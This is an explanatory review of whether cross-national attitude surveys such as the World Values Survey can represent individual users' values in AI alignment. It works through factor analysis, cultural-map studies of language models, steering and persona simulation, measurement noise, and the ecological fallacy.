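# Can cross-national attitude surveys stand in for individual users' values in AI alignment?

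## What are these surveys, and what would it take for one to stand in for a person?

In a cross-national attitude survey, interviewers ask samples of people in many countries largely the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust, and researchers compare the answers across countries. The best known is the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, use these surveys as a ready-made record of human values. They compare a chatbot's answers with those of a country's respondents, or tell the chatbot to answer as someone from that country would. But the surveys describe populations, and a chatbot mostly talks to one person at a time. Whether a population's answers reveal much about that person's wishes is a measurement question that needs its own evidence.

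Caterina, a hypothetical nurse in Bari, in southern Italy, has a permanent job at a hospital twenty minutes from her parents. A hospital in Rotterdam has offered her a better one, and she asks an AI assistant what she should do. A good answer depends on how much her parents, her security and her own plans matter to her, and the assistant has no record of that. Its developer could use survey data to supply the missing information in two ways.

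One way, which we will call country-average substitution, is to treat Caterina as the average Italian. The developer looks up Italy's position in the survey, assigns it to her, and shapes the answer to fit, using no fact about her except where she lives. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested a clear case of this by telling OpenAI's GPT models to answer as an average human being born and living in a given country. They recommend the technique to users who want less cultural bias in a model's writing.

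The other way, individual-score substitution, is to ask Caterina the survey's questions and calculate her own position on axes that researchers derived from other people's answers. This no longer relies on the Italian average, but it still relies on the researchers' choice of which questions count and how to combine them. If Italians turned out to disagree widely among themselves, the country average would be a poor stand-in for Caterina, but her own score would be unaffected. If the axes turned out to have no bearing on how people like to be advised, neither substitution would work.

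### The surveys

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes the World Values Survey (WVS) as a series of national surveys in nearly 100 countries, run in rounds called waves. Wave 7 reached 66 countries with 259 core questions. Respondents mostly choose from fixed answers, such as a point on a scale from 1 to 10, a degree of agreement, or an item on a card. According to WVS Indonesia, the survey's Indonesian branch, interviews are mainly done face to face in people's homes. The wave 5 rules, listed in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, required at least 1,200 completed interviews in most countries, from a sample representing everyone aged 18 and over in private households, whatever their citizenship or language.

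The sampling is a little looser than users of the data tend to assume. Kazemi and colleagues describe random probability samples, in which chance alone decides who gets an interview. But a brochure from the World Values Survey (WVS) says only that such samples are "aimed for where possible", and the IHSN catalogue has separate rules for countries that use quotas, where interviewers fill set numbers of groups such as young women or older men. This may not matter much for comparing countries. For representing individual users, it matters more that each respondent takes part in only one wave. *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, notes this about the combined WVS and European data, which can therefore track countries over time but not individual people.

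Translation adds some noise too. The core questionnaire is mandatory, but it has to be translated into local languages, and Kazemi and colleagues had native speakers check the translations. One item in English asks whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, but Vietnamese respondents are asked whether children suffer when she spends too much time working, which is easier to agree with.

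Most alignment studies rely on Wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS). Its fieldwork ran from 2017 to 2022, partly during the Covid-19 pandemic (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*). An eighth wave started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page.

The European Values Study is older than the World Values Survey. *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), by the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, traces both programmes to a single European study of 1981. Under the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023), the two share a common core of questions and each adds its own. The first country in the current European round began fieldwork in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline. Researchers often merge the two datasets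 as the Integrated Values Surveys. Tao and colleagues used 393,536 individual responses from the merged data, covering 112 countries and territories.

The European Social Survey is a separate project dating from 2002. According to Wightman and colleagues, it covers people aged 15 and over in private households, and some blocks of questions repeat every round while others rotate. Round 11, in 2023 and 2024, had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel.

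Much of this literature uses two value frameworks alongside the surveys. Geert Hofstede's framework describes national cultures by dimensions such as individualism and power distance. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* recounts that he derived these dimensions from a questionnaire for IBM employees, partly by factor analysis. Shalom Schwartz's theory identifies ten basic values (19 in the refined version) that people hold to different degrees. *AI Psychometrics* explains that researchers usually measure these values by asking respondents to read a one-line portrait of someone, such as a woman who thinks being creative is important, and rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to that person. The European Social Survey includes 21 such portraits.

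### From ten answers to two axes

The axes that alignment researchers borrow most often come from factor analysis, a method that summarises many correlated answers by a few underlying dimensions. An invented example shows how it works. Interviewers ask several hundred people how important God is to them, how often they pray, and how much it matters that children learn religious faith. The answers to the questions on God and prayer correlate at 0.72, those on God and children's faith at 0.63, and those on prayer and children's faith at 0.56. A single hidden dimension, religiosity, would produce exactly this pattern if the three questions reflected it with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because the model makes the correlation between two questions the product of their strengths:

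0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Statisticians call these strengths loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in answers to a question that the dimension accounts for, which is 81 percent for the importance of God and 49 percent for children's faith. If the analyst includes questions about trusting strangers and signing petitions, which correlate with each other but hardly at all with the religious questions, one dimension can no longer reproduce the correlations, so the analyst adds a second.

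The arithmetic leaves several choices to the analyst. It produces loadings, and the analyst supplies the name "religiosity". With two or more dimensions, the analyst can also rotate the axes without any loss of fit. The common varimax rotation picks the angle at which each question belongs, as nearly as possible, to only one axis. The analyst can also correlate either individual answers across people or national averages across countries. Both are legitimate, but they may give different dimensions.

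Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's two axes run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Five questions represent each axis. The table lists the questions as they appear in the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* and in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*, which sorts them by axis. The last column gives each question's correlation with its axis across 65 societies in the 1990 and 1996 surveys.

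| Question | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation with axis |
|---|---|---|
| *Traditional versus secular-rational* | | |
| How important is God in your life? (1–10) | Very important | 0.91 |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Obedience and religious faith, over independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Is abortion justifiable? (1–10) | Never | 0.78 |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Very proud | 0.78 |
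| Would greater respect for authority be good or bad, or don't you mind? | Good | 0.72 |
| *Survival versus self-expression* | | |
| Which two of four national goals matter most? | Order and stable prices | 0.86 |
| How happy are you? | Not very happy | 0.81 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1–10) | Never | 0.78 |
| Have you signed a petition, or might you? | Have not and would not | 0.77 |
| Can you trust most people? | You have to be very careful | 0.56 |

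Two of the ten are small indices. For the index on children, interviewers code each quality 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not. The index adds the codes for religious faith and obedience and subtracts those for independence and determination, so someone who picks only the first pair scores −2 and someone who picks only the second scores +2. On the national goals index, respondents score 1 (materialist) if they choose keeping order and fighting rising prices, 3 (postmaterialist) if they choose free speech and more say in government, and 2 for any mixture.

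To place countries on the map, Tao and colleagues followed the procedure that the WVS Association publishes. They standardised the ten answers and ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on individual respondents from all countries together. After a varimax rotation every respondent had two scores, one for survival versus self-expression (PC1) and one for traditional versus secular values (PC2). Fixed formulas then stretch and shift them onto the scale of the published map:

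PC1′ = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

PC2′ = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's coordinates are the mean of its respondents' rescaled scores in each survey year, averaged over the years. If Caterina has a PC1 score of 1.0 and her neighbour has −0.6, their rescaled scores are 2.19 and −0.71. If they were Italy's only respondents, the country's score would be 0.74, which matches neither of theirs. Egypt and four other countries have no coordinates because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

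This procedure calculates coordinates for people before countries, so using a person's own scores to stand in for their values needs no new method. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* describes maps of single countries in which each respondent is a point scattered about the national mean. The two coordinates summarize differences between countries better than differences between individuals. In Tao and colleagues' analysis of individuals, the two components accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected if the questions were unrelated. For differences between countries, Inglehart and Welzel report more than 70 percent from ten indicators. Averaging removes most of the variation among people in the same country, and two numbers summarize what remains much better. Since the 39 percent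 comes from a pooled sample, it also includes differences between countries, and the figure within a single country could well be lower.

### What the substitution has to assume

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its users take it to measure. It depends on the interpretation, so the same ten answers can be good evidence of how the Italian public differs from the Swedish and poor evidence of what Caterina wants to hear about Rotterdam. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), builds an AI benchmark from the WVS and treats validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence. For the two axes, Johnson relies on their stability over successive waves. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores in one wave correlate with their scores in the next at 0.95 for survival versus self-expression and 0.92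 for the traditional axis. Every wave has new respondents, so these figures don't show whether Caterina would land in the same spot five years from now. Johnson limits her benchmark to national aggregates and warns that values within a country are rarely homogeneous.

Getting from the survey to Caterina's wishes takes up to five assumptions:

1. The axes order people within a country, as well as ordering countries.
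2. A country's position is informative about its residents.
3. The questions measure the same thing everywhere.
4. The axes mean what their names say.
5. A person's position predicts what they want from an assistant.

Substituting a country's average for a person's values works only if the average is informative about individual residents. If Caterina answers the ten questions herself, we can use her own score however much Italians vary. Scholars disagree about how informative country averages are. Inglehart and Welzel hold that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them, though they grant that "individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map". Wightman and colleagues cite Ronald Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them.

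Individual-score substitution depends most on the scores ordering people correctly within a country. Countries with more trusting people also tend to have more people who sign petitions, but this doesn't show that trusting Italians are more likely to sign than other Italians. Inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages is the ecological fallacy. If trust, petition-signing and happiness are nearly unrelated among Italians, Caterina's self-expression score is a sum of unrelated answers, and another Italian with the same score may have almost nothing in common with her. A developer who uses country averages can avoid this problem by working with each question separately instead of using the axes. The problem returns if the developer gives Caterina Italy's position on an axis and treats it as a trait of hers.

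Both substitutions also require the questions to measure the same thing in the same way across countries, which survey methodologists call measurement invariance. Italy's position is meaningful only relative to other countries' positions, and Caterina's own score depends on weights that come from respondents in all the surveyed countries, including Vietnam and Nigeria. This requirement is less strict if the developer only wants to compare her with other Italians, but then the weights should come from Italians alone.

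The name of an axis can also suggest more than its questions measure. In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel describe the survival end of the second axis in terms of economic and physical security, low trust and intolerance of out-groups. They tie both axes to modernization theory, which holds that economic development changes values in predictable ways. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement instead describes the second axis as how far individuals plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. That is Caterina's dilemma, but none of the five questions on the axis mentions relatives. If an assistant took a high self-expression score as a sign that she would leave her parents behind, it would be relying on the label and whatever correlation lies behind it, because nobody asked her about her family.

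Even if we measured Caterina's values perfectly, we would still have to infer what she wants from an assistant. She could be devout and still want career advice with no religion in it, or distrust most people and like a chatty tone. Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations, and the same caution should apply to users' answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people's own positions correlate at 0.5 with their country's average position and at 0.3 with some preference about assistants. If country is related to the preference only through a person's own position, the two correlations multiply to 0.15, and country accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in the preference. Asking each person the ten questions raises the correlation to 0.3, which accounts for 9 percent. Better sampling or translation could raise that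 figure only by making a person's position a better predictor of the preference.

Researchers have had few tools for estimating that last correlation. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that there was no validated instrument for measuring how users perceive an AI system's alignment with their values. The researchers built a 13-item scale and tested it on 607 users across a range of AI scenarios. Its two components are value understanding and value manifestation. A researcher could now give the same people this scale and the ten WVS questions to see whether their position on the map predicts which assistant they regard as aligned with them.

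## How does alignment research use the surveys?

Alignment researchers use the surveys to compare a model's answers with a country's, push a model towards a country's answers, have a model answer as invented respondents, or label text with the surveys' categories. They rarely use them to find out what a particular user wants from an assistant. The table sorts these uses by what a researcher claims when the results are good.

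| Use | Claim | Whom or what it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a model on the cultural map | The model's answers are closer to some countries' averages than to others' | The model, relative to populations |
| Matching a distribution | The model spreads its answers over the options as a country's people do | A population |
| Steering | A prompt or other intervention moves the model's answers towards a country's | A population |
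| Simulating respondents | A set of invented people, taken together, answers as a real population does | A population |
| Labelling responses | A given response expresses, say, traditional rather than secular values | A text |

Researchers can also use simulation and labelling to make claims about a person like Caterina, but they have to check the simulated answers or labels against what an actual person says or chooses.

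### Comparing a model with a country

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for most of this work. In one of them, Tao and colleagues put the ten map questions to five GPT models, telling each model to answer as an average human being, a typical person, a world citizen and so on. They converted the answers into map coordinates as they had for human respondents and measured the straight-line distance to each country:

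d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and all five models' answers leaned towards self-expression values. The Finnish figure compares the model's average answers with the Finnish average. It doesn't show that GPT-4o answers each of the ten questions as Finns do, because different sets of answers can give the same coordinates.

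The other paper compares whole distributions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in Wave 7 of the WVS. They took their cue from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each question they recorded the probability that a model from the AI company Anthropic gave to each option, and compared it with the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution C, the distance is

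JS(P, C) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(C‖M)), where M = ½(P + C)

and KL(P‖M) is the sum over options of P × log₂(P/M). The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose that answer. If we treat these as the only two options, the model's similarity is about 0.55 to the United States and 0.22 to Russia. Over the whole dataset, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

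Matching a distribution makes sense if the aim is to represent a public fairly, but it is a poor way to guess what one person thinks. A model that matched Americans exactly would score perfectly on this measure. It would favour the economy 41.2 percent of the time and democracy 58.8 percent of the time, whoever was asking, and would agree with a randomly chosen American about 52 percent of the time (0.412² + 0.588²). A model that always favoured democracy would score worse but agree with 59 percent of Americans.

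Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that averaging within a country hides a lot of disagreement. They also say the surveys have limited construct validity when applied to language models, because they were not designed for that purpose. Anthropic repeats this caution on the dataset's download page.

### Steering a model towards a culture

After finding that models' answers were close to Finland's and far from Jordan's, researchers tried to shift them. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country, and the average distance between its answers and that country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance shrank for 71 percent of countries. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

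Durmus and colleagues give an example of a model attributing a view to Russians that most of them do not hold. About 31 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, about the same share as Americans. When the researchers asked the model how someone from Russia would respond, it assigned a 73.9 percent probability to "morally unacceptable" and explained that Russians hold traditional family values and follow Orthodox morality.

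Later work has found similar limits. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Asking a model to answer from a country's cultural perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than asking in the country's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English. The models' answers remained close to values typical of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Tao and colleagues' procedure on open models, using software to search for the prompt that brings a model's answers closest to the target country's. These prompts beat handwritten ones in most settings, but not all.

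Users seldom ask an assistant to answer as a typical person from their country. They are more likely to mention in passing where they come from. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the difference matters. They chose 101 WVS questions and 13 pairings of a country with an interview language, such as Egypt with Arabic and Canada with French. Four models answered every question for each pairing under four prompts, giving 21,008 responses (101 × 13 × 4 × 4). One prompt contained only the question, in the interview language. The others added that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

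To score a response, the researchers measured how far it lay from the answers of the country's WVS respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted this from the same gap for the model's answer to the plain English question:

directional alignment = d(baseline answer, human answers) − d(prompted answer, human answers)

A positive number means the prompt brought the model closer to the country. When the prompt was only the question in the local language, the comparison group was everyone interviewed in that language.

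| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but GPT-5.4's gap still fell by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Mentioning the user's country changed GPT-5.4's answers considerably but closed about 2 percent of its gap, and it made Qwen slightly worse. The gains were largest on religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States. Questions about trust in institutions were difficult throughout. The models seem to capture the broad contrasts between countries but little of the finer detail.

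No prompt could have closed the whole gap, because the model has to pick one option and the score compares that option with the full spread of a country's answers. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, every point on the scale is the same distance, 0.5, from the human answers, so the prompt makes no difference. On any ordered question, the country's median answer scores best. A model can therefore get the best possible score by treating everyone as the median citizen, which a user with unusual views would want it to avoid.

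Wedgwood and colleagues write that the benchmark is "about aggregate distributions, not about any individual's beliefs", and that even an accurate forecast for a country does not justify stereotyping its people. They also take no position on whether a model should change its answers because a user mentions a country.

It is also possible to steer a model without relying on a prompt. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, intervened on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while processing text. They had Gemini write dilemmas based on the ten map questions. They then gave a model each dilemma twice, once with the traditional option attached and once with the secular one, and recorded the difference in activations. The average difference over many dilemmas is a steering vector v. Adding it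 to the activations h while the model answers a new dilemma pushes the answer towards secular values, or towards traditional ones if the multiplier α is negative:

h′ = h + αv

The researchers tried this on three small open models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. Combining the vector with a country prompt brought the models closer to the targets, on average, than either did alone. But the researchers could not shift the models along one axis without also shifting them 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other. Dang and colleagues note that the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries, so the models may have learned a real regularity. That correlation is between national averages, however, and it would be an ecological fallacy to infer from it that the axes correlate among individual Danes.

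Their more detailed country prompt substitutes country averages for an individual's answers. For each question, they calculated the country's mean, found the nearest answer option, and combined the results into a profile of one person with a common local name. On a question that splits the country, such as abortion, the profile may fit hardly anybody.

### Simulating respondents

Researchers can use the surveys to simulate many different people instead of one average citizen. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) defined ten variables from the World Values Survey, including religiosity, trust and national pride, and took all 93,312 possible combinations of their values. A language model turned each combination into a character with a name, age, job, country and short biography, then answered survey questions as that character.

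The researchers compared groups of characters with groups of real respondents, such as city-dwelling Europeans with a university-level education. Overall agreement was 0.79 to 0.81, where 1 means identical distributions, but fewer than 60 percent of the comparisons on individual questions met the stricter of their two thresholds. On the cultural map, very happy characters who trust most people gathered in one region, and unhappy, distrustful ones in the opposite region. This may be weak evidence about real people, because every combination occurs exactly once, which makes happiness and trust unrelated among the characters. The two groups could end up in opposite regions simply because both questions count towards the same axis. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns may come from generating every combination, that some combinations may hardly exist in real populations, and that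 the characters do not correspond to real individuals.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) simulated ten countries, nine of them on the outer edge of the map. For Moldova, for example, they sampled people from the Moldovan WVS data and turned each person's answers to the map questions into a short written description. They gave a model one description at a time, had it answer 35 other WVS questions as that person, and averaged its answers. For most models and countries, the averages were closer to the real ones than when the prompt named only a country or described people by traits such as age and education. The largest improvements were for countries such as Ghana that have little presence in training data. Once a description included a person's values, adding nationality helped only modestly. This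 is mildly encouraging for individual-score substitution, since it suggests that a few of a person's answers carry much of the information in their nationality, at least for predicting averages.

The simulated people still agreed with one another too much. Abels and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the probability p of each answer option, where r is the option's position on the scale:

q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

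Raising T spreads the probability more evenly over the options. This would normally move the average towards the middle of the scale, so β is chosen to keep the average where it was. T was set for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the spread of the simulated answers then came close to that of the human answers.

A simulation could reproduce a population's answers without matching any individual's. Suppose that on a four-point question about the importance of religion, Caterina answers 4 and her neighbour answers 1, but the simulation gives Caterina a 1 and her neighbour a 4. The average and spread are correct even though both individual answers are wrong. Abels and colleagues say that their accuracy for populations does not imply accuracy for individual responses. The WVS data would allow a direct test, because the real people on whom the descriptions are based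 also answered many of the 35 questions. A researcher could compare each simulated person's answers with the real person's and see how often the model does better than guessing the country's most common answer.

### Labelling responses by the values they express

The dilemmas that Dang and colleagues used for steering are also examples of labelling. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Supporting the plan is labelled secular-rational, and opposing it is labelled traditional. These labels describe the two options rather than any population or user. They become claims about a person when someone treats a choice between the options as a sign of the chooser's values. The Community Alignment study, for example, applied the survey axes to chatbot responses that people chose between.

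To check their labels, Dang and colleagues had two human annotators and a language model judge whether each of 300 dilemmas fitted its survey topic, was neutral between the options and was realistic. By majority vote, 296 passed. As a second check, they asked 65 people in Vietnam both the original survey questions and the matching dilemmas. For six of the ten values, a person's survey answer predicted their choice in the dilemmas on at least one statistical test.

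The second check is more relevant here because it compares the same people's survey answers and choices. It also gives the labels much less support. With 65 respondents from one country, the tests may have missed real but weak links for the other four values. But a sensible label could also fail. For example, an atheist might oppose the holiday plan because her family would lose its one shared week at Christmas, and she would be labeled traditional.

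### Are a model's answers stable enough to compare with anyone's?

We can say that GPT-4o's answers are close to Finland's only if they stay roughly the same when we reword the questions slightly. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying ten people on a topic, counted how many of them were in favour, and repeated this with varied prompts. Correlations between repeated results were lower for the models than for repeated samples of real WVS respondents, where they ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. A model's consistency also predicted how well it matched a population's opinions better than its skill in the language did.

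Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to twelve models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the prompt stays the same and only the random seed changes. The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the prompt, which vary the description of the respondent and use a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The denominator is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to the question. In a made-up example, a model's answers on the importance of God have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 0.8 across prompts, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.0. The ratio is then (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad hold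 that when the ratio is above 1, asking once cannot reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of a model and a question, and its median was 0.87. Results were worst for questions on abortion and national goals. Bigger models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Three further pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer: Llama 3.1 on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, on national pride. Without those answers, neither model has a position on the map.

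Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting brought GPT-4o 0.85 units closer to its target country on average. The units may not be equivalent, because Nguyen and Ahmad derived their map from country averages and Tao and colleagues derived theirs from individual answers, although both used the same rescaling formulas.

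The denominator of the ratio is a strange choice because it measures how much twelve models differ from one another, while the cultural map is used to compare models with countries. If the models all gave similar answers, the denominator would shrink and the ratio would rise, even if every model's answers were good enough to tell Sweden from Jordan. Adding a few models with unusual answers would make all the others look more reliable. To find out which country a model resembles, we should compare its noise with the differences between countries. In the made-up example, if countries' averages on the importance of God had a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.48. To compare the model with Caterina, we would use the spread among Italians.

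The ratio also describes a single round of questions. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for most of their models, which would cut random wording noise to about a third if the effects of the wordings were independent. Averaging can't remove the effect of tone, because all ten wordings were neutral. Nguyen and Ahmad call the ratio a test of reliability, not validity, so a model could pass it on every question and we could still learn nothing about culture from its answers.

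Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used a better yardstick, the variation between countries in human answers. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data on a scale from 0 to 1. The instability is therefore not just a product of comparing models with one another.

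In their second test, Khan and colleagues examined whether a model that matches a culture on some dimensions will match it on others. They grouped 65 countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and then again using only some of them. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping hardly better than chance, both in the human data and in answers from models playing the countries. This is a reason for caution about characterising a culture by two coordinates, although the study did not test the Inglehart-Welzel axes.

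They also show that a forced choice can create a preference. GPT-4o appeared to rank nationalities when it had to choose which country's lives to save, but when it was also given a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. Dang and colleagues force a choice between two options because models often give neutral answers, so the forced choice may also have created some of the values they measured.

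In the third test, Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from 15 countries and compared the results with real people's answers to each question. With a prompt from earlier research, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. They conclude that people from another country are a better proxy for a country's views than a model instructed to imitate it. GPT-4o's success on Jordan does not necessarily contradict this, because a model can get two coordinates right while getting many of the answers behind them wrong.

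The comparison is also biased against the models, because it sets each model's single answer per question against national averages, which tend to lie close together. One German's answers to the 180 questions would probably also be farther from the German average than the French average is.

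## Do patterns found between countries also hold between people?

A developer who scores Caterina on the axes of the cultural map assumes that answers that correlate across countries also correlate among Italians. Assuming this without evidence is the ecological fallacy.

### Robinson's census figures

Scholars have long warned against assuming that patterns between groups also hold between people. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, and the name "ecological fallacy" to the sociologist Hanan Selvin, who used it in 1958. In the best-known demonstration, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 United States census to calculate how strongly illiteracy correlated with being Black and with being born abroad. He did this for individuals aged ten and over, for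 the percentages in the 48 states, and for the percentages in the Census Bureau's nine groups of states.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate even changes sign. About 9.9 percent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of people born in the country, so the correlation between individuals is positive. But immigrants tended to live in states where few people were illiterate, which makes the correlation between states negative. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives.

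This can happen because averages don't show how many people gave each combination of answers. Suppose that 50 out of 100 Italians trust most people and 50 have signed a petition. Both averages are 50 percent, but the correlation between trusting and signing could be 1, if the signers are the 50 trusting people, or −1, if they are the other 50.

The size of the groups also affects the correlation. Merging the states into nine divisions raised the first correlation from 0.773 to 0.946, although the data on individuals had not changed. As Robinson explains, merging areas usually strengthens the correlation between their averages, so a strong correlation between whole countries is weak evidence of a strong one between people.

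Robinson's contemporaries used averages because they had no data on individuals. Researchers who use the WVS don't have that reason, since the survey records each respondent's answers.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Robinson also gave an equation that connects the correlations. Rearranged, it splits the correlation between two attitudes X and Y, calculated over everyone in every country, into a part that comes from differences between countries and a part that comes from differences within them:

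r_pooled = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within

Here r_between is the correlation between country averages, and r_within is the average correlation among people in the same country. The square of η_X is the share of the variance in X that lies between countries, called the intraclass correlation. If this share is the same for both attitudes, the equation reduces to a weighted average of r_between and r_within.

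Suppose that 15 percent of the variance of each attitude lies between countries, that the country averages correlate at 0.8, and that people within a country correlate at only 0.05. Then

r_pooled = 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.0425 ≈ 0.16

For an assistant talking to Caterina, the relevant figure is 0.05, because the assistant can easily find out that she lives in Italy. If it then learns that she is one standard deviation above the Italian average on the first attitude, its best guess for the second is 0.05 standard deviations above the Italian average, which is barely different from the average itself. If it mistakenly used the country-level figure, it would guess 0.8 standard deviations above.

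The correlation of 0.8 between countries is useful for comparing Italy with Sweden. The pooled correlation of 0.16 is the right figure for a person whose country the assistant doesn't know, but about three quarters of it comes from differences between countries, which make up only 15 percent of the variance. A factor analysis of everyone's answers together starts from pooled correlations like this one, so the weights in Caterina's score could mostly reflect how countries differ, even if the analyst used only individual answers.

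### How well do the ten questions hold together?

The invented figures above are extreme. We can estimate the correlations for the actual map questions from the share of variance that the two axes explain. That share is a little over 70 percent for countries in Inglehart and Welzel's analysis and 39 percent for individuals in Tao and colleagues'.

Each axis has five questions. If any two questions on the same axis correlate at r, then the variance of each component is 1 + 4r, because every question counts once for itself and r times for each of the other four. The share of variance that the two axes explain is then

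share = (1 + 4r) / 5

If the questions were unrelated, the axes would explain 20 percent of the variance. The correlation between questions has to be about 0.63 for the axes to explain 70 percent, as they do between countries, but only about 0.24 for them to explain 39 percent, as they do among individuals. The loadings also tend to be higher between countries, where questions correlate with their axes at 0.56 to 0.91. Among individuals, the average loading of a question on its own axis can't be higher than 0.62, the square root of 0.39.

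The 0.24 is still a pooled correlation, and Robinson's equation lets us take out the part that comes from countries. If 15 percent of the variance lies between countries, then

r_within = (0.24 − 0.15 × 0.63) / 0.85 ≈ 0.17

The result depends on the intraclass correlation. If it were 25 percent, the correlation within countries would be 0.11. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites research in which values and personality traits varied 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. That ratio implies an intraclass correlation of 6 to 10 percent and a correlation within countries of around 0.2.

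In a country where half the people trust others and half have signed a petition, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60 percent of trusting people have signed one, compared with 40 percent of distrustful people. With a correlation of 0.63, over 80 percent of trusting people would have signed. So trust helps predict who signs petitions within a country, but much less than one would expect from the map.

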